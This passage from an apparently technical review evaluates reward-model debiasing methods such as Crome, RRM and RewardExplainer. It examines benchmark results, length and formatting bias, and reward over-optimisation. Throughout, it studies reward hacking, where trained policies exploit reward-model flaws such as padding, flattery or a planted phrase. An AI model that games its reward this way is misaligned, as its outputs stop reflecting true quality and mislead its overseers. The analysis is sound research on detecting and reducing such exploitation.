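| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
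| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Half debiasing pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | Half debiasing pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The debiasing pairs added about 30 correct rankings out of 967 for FsfairX, 24 for RM-Mistral and 4 for the Skywork model, which started with the least bias. General accuracy, measured on JudgeBench, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two models.

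RewardHackBench is also a poor test of the biases that He and colleagues injected. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built it from pairs in which the bad answer has one targeted fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. In the legal and professional part, the bad answer keeps the good one's structure and averages 1.01 times as many words. The rest comes from RewardBench's hard chat items. The benchmark therefore contains little padding, and in its category for polished but flawed answers, the debiasing pairs did no better than ordinary data on any of the three reward models.

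On JudgeBiasBench, which comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) and covers a range of judging biases, most of the improvement for FsfairX and RM-Mistral did come from the debiasing pairs. He et al. report only the overall average, so it is unknown how much length, formatting and tone each contributed.

The *HARVE* paper provides a second, narrower piece of evidence. Its main method uses bad answers of this kind to edit a reward model's final layer, but for comparison the researchers also fine-tuned eight reward models on about 160 of the professional pairs, mixed with ordinary data. With five ordinary pairs for every professional pair, accuracy on the faults each model had handled worst rose by about 7 points on average. This is the easiest kind of improvement to get, because the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs. The experiment also had no control trained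 only on ordinary data.

### What has to be known in advance

A hand-picked list of biases leaves out any that the researchers did not think of. Crome needs no such list because it changes only the qualities in its rubric. *RewardExplainer* is also meant to work without one, but its explainer is given many known biases in advance. The explainer's prompt mentions unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of its training examples come from two datasets of known biases, one of them by Bharadwaj and colleagues. The six biases found for RM-Mistral are more specific than these, but most are closely related to them.

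The search also uses only 50 pairs. If a reward model agrees with people on three quarters of them, only about 12 pairs can reveal a bias. A bias that causes one error in twenty would then have a 46% chance of appearing among those pairs, before the two tests and the final filter. Using more pairs would help, and would take few resources compared with training the explainer.

The methods in this section target a named bias, so they don't need a rubric and avoid the mistakes Crome's oracle sometimes makes in identifying what makes an answer good. They rely instead on the original preference label to define quality. If that label is wrong, perhaps because the annotator liked the longer answer, adding a bias to the rejected answer does not correct it. The check in *RewardExplainer* should catch some of these cases.

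### Whether the edit leaves quality intact

Pairs with a bias added to the losing answer are less likely to be mislabeled because of a bad rewrite than causal pairs or ties. Their label stays correct as long as the losing answer remains worse. A causal pair is mislabeled if the rewrite changes quality in the wrong direction, and a tie is mislabeled if the rewrite changes quality at all.

These pairs can still teach a reward model the wrong lesson. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the original sentence about exercise mentions cardiovascular health, muscles and stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and names jogging and cycling, which a user might well want to know. A reward model that learns to reject this answer learns to reject useful detail along with length. The flattering answer also overstates the benefits of exercise, so the reward model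 can learn to reject it for that reason and continue scoring flattery highly.

Checking the rewrites with GPT-4o introduces GPT-4o's own biases, including its preference for flattery. If an added bias makes GPT-4o prefer the losing answer, the check discards the pair. If the pair's label is right, this removes exactly the kind of example that would help correct a biased reward model, so the surviving pairs may underrepresent the strongest cases. The instruction to compare only substance should reduce this effect, though nobody has measured by how much.

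Crome has the same weakness because a language model also checks its rewrites, which have to meet a stricter requirement. The padded answer about global warming passed even though the padding contradicted the facts. In a pair meant to counter verbosity, that error would also leave the label correct but make it less clear what the pair teaches.

### Features that some users want

Because the added feature always loses in these pairs, training on them alone would keep lowering the bonus past zero. In the example with q = 1, the pull on b is still 0.27 at b = 0. Only the ordinary comparisons counteract this, so the proportion of each kind in the training data matters.

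The simple model in which a reward model detects nothing but length makes this visible. If long answers win 65% of ordinary comparisons, the fitted bonus is 0.62. Adding an equal number of pairs in which the long answer always loses gives

ln(0.65 / 1.35) ≈ −0.73,

a penalty larger than the original bonus. *RewardExplainer* uses a milder dose. If its six biases have equal shares and only the padding pairs differ in length, there is one padding pair for every six ordinary comparisons. The long answer then wins 3.9 times out of seven, and the bonus falls to ln(3.9 / 3.1) ≈ 0.23. A real reward model also detects quality, which explains part of why the padded answers lose, so both shifts would be smaller.

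Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing the feature with the right answer as often as with the wrong one. For reward models, this would mean padding the winner in half of the pairs, provided that it still deserves to win. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor He and colleagues do this, and the result for lists fits the prediction that one-sided pairs can over-correct. *Reward Bias Substitution* also raises the possibility that removing one bias redirects optimisation towards another.

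The selection rules make it harder for a reward model to learn exceptions. Bharadwaj and colleagues' labelling prompt asks whether the user wanted a list, but their published rule for choosing pairs considers only whether either answer contains one. *RewardExplainer* keeps a pair only if the winner lacks the feature, which excludes every case where a good answer uses it. Causal pairs have an advantage because their rubric depends on the prompt. When a user asked for a table, Crome's oracle counted the table as part of the answer's quality and made a pair in which the answer without it loses. The advantage disappears if the oracle writes a poor rubric, and Crome's conciseness pairs can also train the model to penalize length in general.

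One of the six biases is toward precise statements of uncertainty. For the user who asked about 70% accuracy, the rewrite adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the prompt. But the user did mention a variation of about 2 points, so "between 68% and 72%" would be a better answer than "around 70%". A reward model trained to penalize the invented figure may also penalize the useful range, unless other training pairs reward such ranges.

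## What the reward models gain on benchmarks

Crome's main version averaged 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for a plain reward model, all trained on UltraFeedback. The plain model learns only from the original comparisons, while RRM adds pairs made by attaching answers to other prompts. More than half of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety questions, so the average is weak evidence about length, formatting or tone biases.

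### The reward models and their training

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses three base models: Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B from Google, and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The developers turned each into both a pairwise reward model, which reads two answers together, and a Bradley–Terry model, which scores each answer separately. Crome's best results come from the pairwise version, but it can't score a single answer on its own. Standard reinforcement learning requires a model that can.

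The developers trained each reward model for one pass over its data. They ran this training three times for the Gemma-2-9B models and report the average, but only once for those built on the two smaller base models, so the noise in their results is unknown.

### RewardBench

RewardBench's average gives equal weight to its four categories. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, in per cent:

| Version | Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
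|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Plain | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

In the pairwise version, safety accounts for 59% of Crome's lead over RRM and reasoning for another 34%. In the Bradley–Terry version, Crome's 2.0-point lead comes entirely from safety, and Crome is slightly behind RRM on the other three categories combined.

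The same calculation for all six combinations of base model and version gives these differences from RRM, in percentage points:

| Reward model | Average | Safety | Other three categories | Hard chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | +5.3 | +12.4 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | +2.0 | +10.9 | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +1.1 | +7.0 | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | +2.6 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
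| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +4.5 | +7.5 | +3.4 | +6.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | +5.5 | +9.9 | +4.0 | +4.3 |

Crome improves the safety score in every case, but its effect on the other categories depends on the base model. A surface bias should do the most damage in hard chat, where the wrong answers are polished but off-target. Crome beats the plain model there in all six cases but scores below RRM in three. The 3.3-point deficit on Gemma-2-9B is about six times its standard error over three runs, so it is unlikely to be noise.

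Crome also did slightly worse on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons. The pairwise version ranked 74.0% correctly, compared with 74.6% for the plain model and 75.2% for RRM. This isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the held-out comparisons presumably share the biases of the training data, and a reward model that stops using length to predict the winner should lose some accuracy on them. The 0.6-point drop from the plain model fits this explanation but is too small to be much evidence for it.

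### Where the safety gain comes from

UltraFeedback contains few unsafe prompts, so the plain model has little chance to learn when a refusal is the better answer. Crome may mostly be filling that gap. The developers also trained reward models on 20,000 prompts from Skywork's preference data, a stronger dataset, which makes it possible to compare Crome with simply using better data. The averages below are the means of the four published category scores:

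| Training data | Method | RewardBench average | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (20,000) | Plain | 78.7 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 81.8 |
| Skywork (20,000) | Plain | 85.4 | 75.2 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| Skywork (20,000) | RRM | 88.6 | 82.1 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Skywork (20,000) | Crome | 90.4 | 83.4 | 91.4 | 90.8 |

Switching the plain model's training data from UltraFeedback to Skywork raised its average score by 6.6 points, as much as using Crome did on the full UltraFeedback data. The plain model trained on Skywork also scored higher on safety and hard chat than the main Crome model trained on UltraFeedback.

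On Skywork data, Crome's lead over RRM shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.8, and its safety lead shrinks from 12.4 to 1.2. Its largest lead is 3.3 points, in reasoning. Crome is ahead in all four categories, which suggests a small but real benefit, though the developers give no standard deviations for these runs.

Crome's data may also have targeted safety directly. The published prompt for degrading an answer is labeled "Non-Safety", which suggests that the developers used a separate prompt for safety questions, though the appendix doesn't include one. If they did, part of the gain could come from instructions written for unsafe requests rather than from the general method of changing one criterion at a time.

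The amount of data doesn't explain Crome's lead over RRM. Giving RRM more examples barely helped. The developers also trained Crome on a third fewer examples than the roughly 230,000 in RRM's training set, and it still averaged 85.95% on RewardBench. That is two points below its score with the full training set but well above RRM's score.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench. In most of its categories, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The focus category tests whether the model can recognize answers that stay on topic. The ties category uses questions with several equally good answers, which the model should score similarly to each other and higher than the wrong ones.

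| Category | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.7 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Precise instruction-following | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| Safety | 54.9 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Focus | 58.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Ties | 77.9 | 79.9 | 81.9 |
| Average | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |

Crome's average is 1.6 points above RRM's. Without safety, the two averages are practically equal, at about 62.9%.

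The rise in factuality is good evidence that the causal pairs help, since accuracy is a common rubric criterion and the answers in many pairs differ in it. RRM, which never edits an answer's content, did worse on factuality than the plain model.

Crome scored below both of the other models in precise instruction-following and maths. The percentages match test sets of 160 and 183 questions respectively, so Crome got only nine and eight fewer questions right than RRM, which could easily be chance. Still, these results don't support the idea that Crome improves reasoning in general, although reasoning was its second-largest gain on the original RewardBench.

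In the OpenRubrics experiments, rubrics helped a lot with precise instructions, but the judge was given the rubric. Crome's reward model isn't given one, and training on pairs built around broad criteria such as clarity may teach it little about checking whether a response meets a word count or avoids a given letter.

### Reworded questions

The main chart for reWordBench shows Crome 9.1 points ahead of RRM. Elsewhere in the paper, the lead is 8.4, 8.0 or 7.0 points. The difference probably comes from mixing single runs with averages:

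| Reported lead | Crome | RRM | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 73.07 | 63.92 | One training run of each |
| 8.4 | 73.07 | 64.68 | One run of Crome, average of three for RRM |
| 8.0 | 72.71 | 64.68 | Average of three runs of each |
| 7.0 | not given | not given | Possibly a misprint for 8.0 |

The RewardBench scores printed beside these figures support this reading. The abstract of the June 2025 preprint of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives gains of 13.2 points in safety and 7.2 in reasoning, which match the scores from a single run. The ICLR abstract gives 12.4 and 7.1, which match the average of three runs. The best estimate for reWordBench is therefore 8.0.

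Much of that average gain on reWordBench also comes from safety. Four of the 23 alterations in the chart put a jailbreak prompt before a harmful request, and they account for about 62% of the total gain. Crome leads RRM by around 50 points on two of these and by 28 on a third. Its average lead on the other 19 alterations is 4.2 points.

The jailbreak gains also depend on the base model. In the pairwise version built on Qwen, Crome scored 20.6 points above RRM on one of the four jailbreaks and 4.5 to 9.0 points below it on the other three.

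One alteration tests the effect of formatting directly by swapping the formats of the correct and wrong solutions in RewardBench's maths items. Crome beat RRM on the swapped items by 24.5 points in the main version and by 13.7 to 24.6 points in the other five. Each of these leads was larger than the corresponding lead on the unaltered reasoning items. With Gemma as the oracle, the lead on the swapped items fell to 8.3 points. These results are the most consistent evidence that Crome makes a reward model rely less on format, although they cover only one pair of formats in one subject.

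Another alteration adds the losing piece of Python code after the winning one, and vice versa. The added code never runs, because the first function has already returned its result. On this alteration, Crome scored 31.1 points below RRM in the main version but 19.8 points above it in the pairwise version built on Qwen. Because these results differ so much, neither is strong evidence about Crome in general.

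A reward model that scores higher on the original items will usually score higher on altered ones too. The developers therefore also measured robustness more narrowly, as the percentage of its original accuracy that each pairwise model loses on altered items. Crome lost 19.8%, RRM 21.5% and the plain model 21.8%. If Crome had lost as large a share as RRM, its reWordBench score would be only one or two points lower, so most of its 8-point lead comes from ranking the original items better. Among the Bradley–Terry models, Crome lost 18.8%, RRM 20.8% and the plain model 19.8%.

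With Skywork data, the plain model averaged 76.4% on reWordBench, RRM averaged 79.7% and Crome averaged 81.6%. Here too, the plain model with Skywork data beat Crome with UltraFeedback.

### A benchmark rebuilt by the developers

Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench when Crome's developers ran these tests, so the developers rebuilt it from the paper and correspondence with its creators. The original used Llama-3-70B to paraphrase text and a small translation model to translate it into Spanish and back. The rebuilt version used GPT-4o for both tasks, and newer OpenAI models to turn text into speech and back.

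The rebuilt versions of these alterations may be easier than the originals, because better tools probably introduce fewer errors. Crome's scores are therefore not comparable with those Wu and colleagues published for other reward models. Comparing Crome, RRM and the plain model is safer because all three were tested on the same items.

Rebuilding should make little difference for alterations that follow a fixed template, such as swapping the maths formats. The jailbreaks, which the developers took from a public collection, are more of a concern. Their choice of prompts could affect the average a lot, because four alterations account for most of the gain. Results on the original items, or with a larger sample of jailbreak prompts, would show how much the choice mattered.

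### When the right answer is shorter

The ICLR version of the paper includes one test of length bias, which uses RewardBench items in which the right answer is at least 20, 50 or 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. With a gap of at least 100 tokens, Crome ranked 83.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the plain model.

These groups overlap, since every item with a gap of 100 tokens also counts towards the other two. Subtracting one group from the next gives separate bands:

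| Right answer shorter by | Items | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–49 tokens | 135 | 71.5% | 73.0% | 82.2% |
| 50–99 tokens | 209 | 67.5% | 68.9% | 83.0% |
| 100 tokens or more | 761 | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |

The plain model gets worse as the wrong answer gets longer, which is what a length bias would produce. Crome's accuracy stays the same.

However, these bands differ in more than length. In one of the paper's examples, the request is "How do I plan a kidnapping?" The right answer is a one-line refusal, and the wrong one gives step-by-step instructions. RRM and the plain model chose the instructions, while Crome chose the refusal. An item like this belongs in the band with the largest length gap, but a reward model can get it right by recognising that the request is dangerous, even if it is biased towards long answers.

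The developers don't report how many of the selected items are refusals, so refusals' share of the gain can only be inferred. On items with a gap of at least 100 tokens, Crome got about 118 more right than RRM. Across RewardBench's 740 safety items, it got a net of about 92 more right. If all of those had short right answers, they would account for up to three quarters of the difference. The share could be higher if Crome gained more than 92 items on refusals and lost some on harmless requests that deserve an answer, because the safety score combines the two.

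Crome does not always choose refusals, though. In another of the paper's examples, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. RewardBench counts a refusal as the right answer, but all three reward models preferred the draft, as many users probably would.

Crome's conciseness pairs may also have taught it to prefer short answers, which would raise its score on this test. Accuracy on the remaining items, where the right answer is longer or the lengths are close, would help check this. The developers don't report it, but the category scores allow a rough estimate. If we treat each score as the share of items in its category ranked correctly, Crome ranked about 93% of the remaining items correctly, the plain model about 92% and RRM about 91%. These figures could be off by a few points because RewardBench doesn't weight all reasoning items equally. Still, they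 show no sign that Crome improved on short answers by doing worse on long ones.

The length test is encouraging, but it can't distinguish a weaker length bias from better judgement of unsafe requests. Repeating the comparison without the safety items would largely separate the two and require no new training.

### Whether the reward model only copies its oracle

The oracle's rewrites could simply pass its own preferences on to the reward model. To test this, the developers had each oracle judge the RewardBench pairs directly:

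| Category | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Crome with Gemini | Gemma-3-27B | Crome with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 97.5 | 93.9 | 97.2 |
| Hard chat | 69.1 | 72.7 | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| Safety | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 94.6 | 85.5 | 91.1 |
| Average | 85.0 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.2 |

The reward models beat their oracles by 2.9 and 2.2 points on average. The developers say this "proves" that Crome does more than copy the oracle's preferences. They suggest that a language model can contain knowledge that it fails to use when a later step depends on it. Writing a worse answer on purpose may also be easier than telling which of two answers is worse, in which case the rewrites would contain information that the oracle's judgments lack.

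However, the oracle judged these pairs without a rubric or special prompting, whereas it had both a rubric and the original preference label when it produced the training data. A fairer comparison would let it write a rubric before judging, though OpenRubrics' mixed results make the outcome hard to predict.

The reward model also learned from the UltraFeedback comparisons, which GPT-4 labelled. The plain model, trained on these alone, scored 97.9% on ordinary chat, well above either oracle. A reward model that combines what it learns from two sources can beat one of them without adding anything of its own. Taking the higher of the plain model's and Gemini's scores in each category gives an average of 86.0%, which is below Crome's 87.9% but accounts for about a third of the 2.9-point lead.

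The safety scores look most like copying from the oracle. The plain model scored 77.5%, Gemini 86.3%, and the reward model trained on Gemini's rewrites 87.0%. With Gemma as the oracle, the reward model scored 2.6 points below Gemma. In reasoning, both reward models beat their oracle and the plain model by more than three points, which is harder to explain as copying.

Crome's gains could come from its rewrites or simply from the oracle's judgments. The best test would be to have the oracle label the same number of ordinary answer pairs and train a reward model on those labels, but this experiment is missing. If that model matched Crome, the rubric and the one-criterion rewrites would just be a complicated way to collect the oracle's opinions. If it scored lower, the difference would be due to the rewrites themselves.

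The choice of oracle also affects how Crome compares with RRM. With Gemma as the oracle, Crome's reWordBench average was 67.9%, about 3 points above RRM's, and it beat RRM on 18 of the 23 alterations. Its hard chat score of 68.8% was lower than RRM's 71.1%, even though RRM needs no oracle.

### Independent tests and RM-Bench

Crome's developers trained all three reward models themselves, including the RRM baseline. A replication by another group would be especially useful with a strong starting dataset such as Skywork's, where Crome's published advantage over RRM is smallest and has the least evidence supporting it.

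RM-Bench would be a better test of formatting bias than either version of RewardBench. It varies style separately from substance, so a reward model can't do well on the hardest comparisons just by recognising dangerous requests or preferring one style. The ICLR paper reports no results on RM-Bench. If Crome works as intended, better formatting on the wrong answer should lower its accuracy much less than that of a plain model trained on the same comparisons. Crome should also be at least as accurate as the plain model when both answers have equal formatting.

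RM-Bench covers only the styles its designers chose to vary. The Crome preprint lists entirely new kinds of spurious features as a limitation and calls Crome's ability to handle them an empirical question. The ICLR version drops this limitation, although none of its added experiments settles the question.

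## Whether the trained policy exploits the reward less

RewardBench and similar tests measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. A policy writes new answers, and optimisation favours those with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates. A reward model can therefore get better at ranking and remain just as easy to exploit. The Crome paper tests for this with DPO and best-of-N sampling. After a correction for length, a policy trained with Crome did better than one trained with RRM, but its answers were nearly as long as those of a policy trained with the plain reward model.

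### Why better ranking is not enough

Suppose that 1% of a policy's answers contain a phrase unrelated to quality, and that the reward model scores any answer with the phrase above any answer without it. In about 2% of random pairs, only one answer has the phrase, and half the time it is the worse one. The flaw therefore lowers ranking accuracy by at most one percentage point. But if the system samples 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it has a 47% chance of keeping an answer with the phrase. Training can raise that chance further, because the policy can learn to write the phrase every time.

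*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a more general limit. After a bias is removed from a reward model, the trained policy may improve, it may start exploiting a different feature, or the correction may go too far and make the policy's answers worse. All three outcomes can produce identical scores on any fixed set of answers, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Telling them apart requires looking at what the policy writes after optimisation.

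The same paper gives an example in which researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm) and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Penalising every token also discourages useful words, so it is less targeted than Crome's pairs. The example shows that this kind of substitution can happen, but not how likely it is with Crome.

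### How researchers measure over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which the true reward falls as the reward model's score rises. Detecting it requires measuring the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements to do so is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

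The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.5 at N = 32. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the gold score peaked at N = 32, all of the improvement would be gone by about N = 60,000. Gao and his co-authors chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

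They found that larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the quality of DPO-type policies, as judged by GPT-4, rises and then falls with further optimization, as it does in reinforcement learning. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

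Gao and colleagues also consider a simple model in which the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise. If quality has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.5, then 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality. Debiasing would reduce the noise and so raise that fraction. But in this model true quality never falls as the proxy score rises, and the gold score did fall, so independent noise can't be the whole explanation. Removing a length bonus might therefore make early optimisation more productive without preventing the later decline.

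### Crome's policies on AlpacaEval

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reports a DPO test in which Gemma-2-9B-IT was trained for three rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote four answers to every prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. Later rounds therefore used answers that earlier rounds had made more common, which gives a policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model than a fixed set of answers would.

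The developers then ran the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each policy's answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge chooses the policy's answer. The evaluation included ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

| Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
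|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.7% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 78.5% | 59.9% | 3,445 |
| ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 1,866 |

The paper doesn't give the unit of length, but it is almost certainly characters. Liu and colleagues used characters for the same benchmark, and their own ODIN policy averaged 1,559. An average of 3,445 tokens would mean several pages per answer.

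The three policies other than ODIN's have nearly the same raw win rate. Crome's advantage appears only in the length-controlled figures, so it depends on how the length correction works.

### What the length correction does

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, designed the correction to estimate how often the judge would prefer a policy's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with

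log-odds of winning = model term + φ tanh(Δ/s) + instruction term.

Here Δ is the policy's answer length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, extra length has little effect beyond a certain point. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length predicts the verdict for that policy. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities gives the length-controlled win rate.

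The correction removes much of the effect of length, but not all of it. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar test on a smaller model, whose length-controlled rate varied between 23% and 29% with the length it was told to write. Crome's lead of 3.7 points over RRM is smaller than either length-controlled range, although the two policies' answers also differ much less in length than concise and verbose answers do.

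Converting the win rates in Crome to log-odds gives a rough idea of how much length contributed to them. After the length correction, the plain policy's log-odds fall from 1.25 to 0.10, RRM's from 1.36 to 0.25, and Crome's from 1.30 to 0.40. On this scale, length accounts for about 92% of the plain policy's lead over GPT-4 Turbo, 82% of RRM's and 69% of Crome's. These are approximations because each win rate is an average over many prompts.

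By this measure, Crome's policy relies less on length than the others, but most of its lead still comes from length. Its answers are only 3.6% shorter than the plain policy's, too small a difference to explain why the length contribution fell by about a fifth. The remaining explanation is a lower φ, meaning that length was a weaker predictor of the verdict among Crome's answers. That could happen if the policy padded less and used the extra words for content, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

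The length correction also has to extrapolate. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters and Crome's average 68% more, so the two may be about equally long on few prompts. The developers give no error margins for the length-controlled rates.

### How much the answers grew

The paper does not report a result for the untuned Gemma-2-9B-IT on this benchmark, so the exact growth in length is unknown. The closest substitute comes from Liu and colleagues, who sampled answers from the same untuned model and used a reward model to select one. Answers selected using RRM averaged 1,770 characters, and those selected from eight samples using the plain reward model averaged 3,072. The untuned average is probably between these two figures.

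If the average answer length before training was near the lower figure, all three policies roughly doubled it, and using Crome instead of the plain reward model prevented about 7% of the growth. If it was 2,500, Crome prevented about 12%.

Crome's answers are about 70% to 80% longer than those of other DPO policies trained from the same model, which have an average length of 2,042 in *AlphaPO* (2025) and 1,900 in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026). Crome's length-controlled win rate is also lower, at 59.9%, compared with 67.8% for the DPO policy in *AlphaPO* and 70.4% for the DPO baseline in *AlphaDPO* (2024).

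In both of those papers, the DPO policy's length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate. *SimPO* (2024) treats this as a sign that a policy barely exploits length. Crome's length-controlled win rate is 18.6 points lower than its raw win rate.

These comparisons don't isolate the reward model's effect, because the training settings also differed. They suggest that something in Crome's DPO procedure, perhaps the three rounds, encouraged long answers whichever reward model labelled the pairs. Crome's reward model reduced this tendency only slightly. The procedure didn't always produce long answers, since the ODIN policy stayed at 1,866 characters under the same test, but ODIN's win rates were also much lower.

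### RRM's results in its own paper

Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect on length. They also started from Gemma-2-9B-IT, but trained their reward models on a larger mix of datasets. For DPO, they sampled five answers to each prompt in a single round and trained for at most two passes over the resulting pairs.

| Method | Reward model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
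|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Plain | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| | RRM | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Plain | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| | RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Plain | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| | RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

With DPO, RRM shortened the answers by 29% and raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points. Choosing from 64 samples instead of 8 raised that rate by 15 points with RRM but by less than 4 with the plain reward model. This would be expected if RRM is harder to exploit, since more of the extra selection favored something other than length.

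In the Crome experiments, however, RRM's policy wrote answers that were 6% longer than the plain policy's. One likely reason is that RRM works by balancing the lengths of winning and losing answers, so it has less to correct if the starting data are less skewed. The three rounds of DPO may also have contributed. RRM's ability to shorten answers didn't carry over to this different setup, and Crome's smaller effect might not carry over to other setups either.

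Liu and colleagues also planted a bias to see whether best-of-N would exploit it. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of the winning answers in the training data. They then added the same phrase to between 5% and 50% of the sampled answers and counted how often the reward models picked an answer that had it. If a reward model always preferred the phrase, best-of-64 would return an answer with it 96% of the time even when only 5% of the samples had it. RRM picked such answers less often than the plain model did. Pairs with irrelevant prompts should remove this kind of bias most easily, because the phrase was the same on every prompt. The test is therefore weaker evidence about biases that apply only to relevant answers.

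### Best-of-N with a GPT-4 judge

Crome's developers also sampled up to 32 answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT for each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. The last column leaves out the ties:

| N | Crome wins | RRM wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 66.7% |
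| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 66.9% |
| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67.4% |

Crome wins about twice as often as RRM at every N, and its results against the plain model are almost the same. The developers say the gains persist even with rare spurious features, which tend to appear only at large N. But if RRM chose answers with such features more often as N grew, Crome should win a larger share of the comparisons that don't end in a tie, and that share barely changes. Crome's lead widens because there are fewer ties, probably since the two reward models pick the same answer less often when they have more to choose from.

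A comparison between two reward models can't show over-optimisation. Both could be picking worse answers at N = 32 than at N = 8, and Crome could still win twice as often as the other model. Comparing each pick with a fixed reference answer would show whether quality keeps rising with N.

The result also depends on GPT-4's known bias toward longer, more formatted answers, and the test doesn't correct for length. The developers don't report how long the chosen answers were. Some of Crome's wins may come from presentation if its picks were longer or more heavily formatted, but if they were shorter, the bias worked against it and its real lead may be larger.

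All three reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so they may share some of the judge's preferences. Any such overlap should help the plain model at least as much as Crome, since the plain model was trained only on that data. The overlap is therefore less likely to explain Crome's lead, although human judges would still be a better test.

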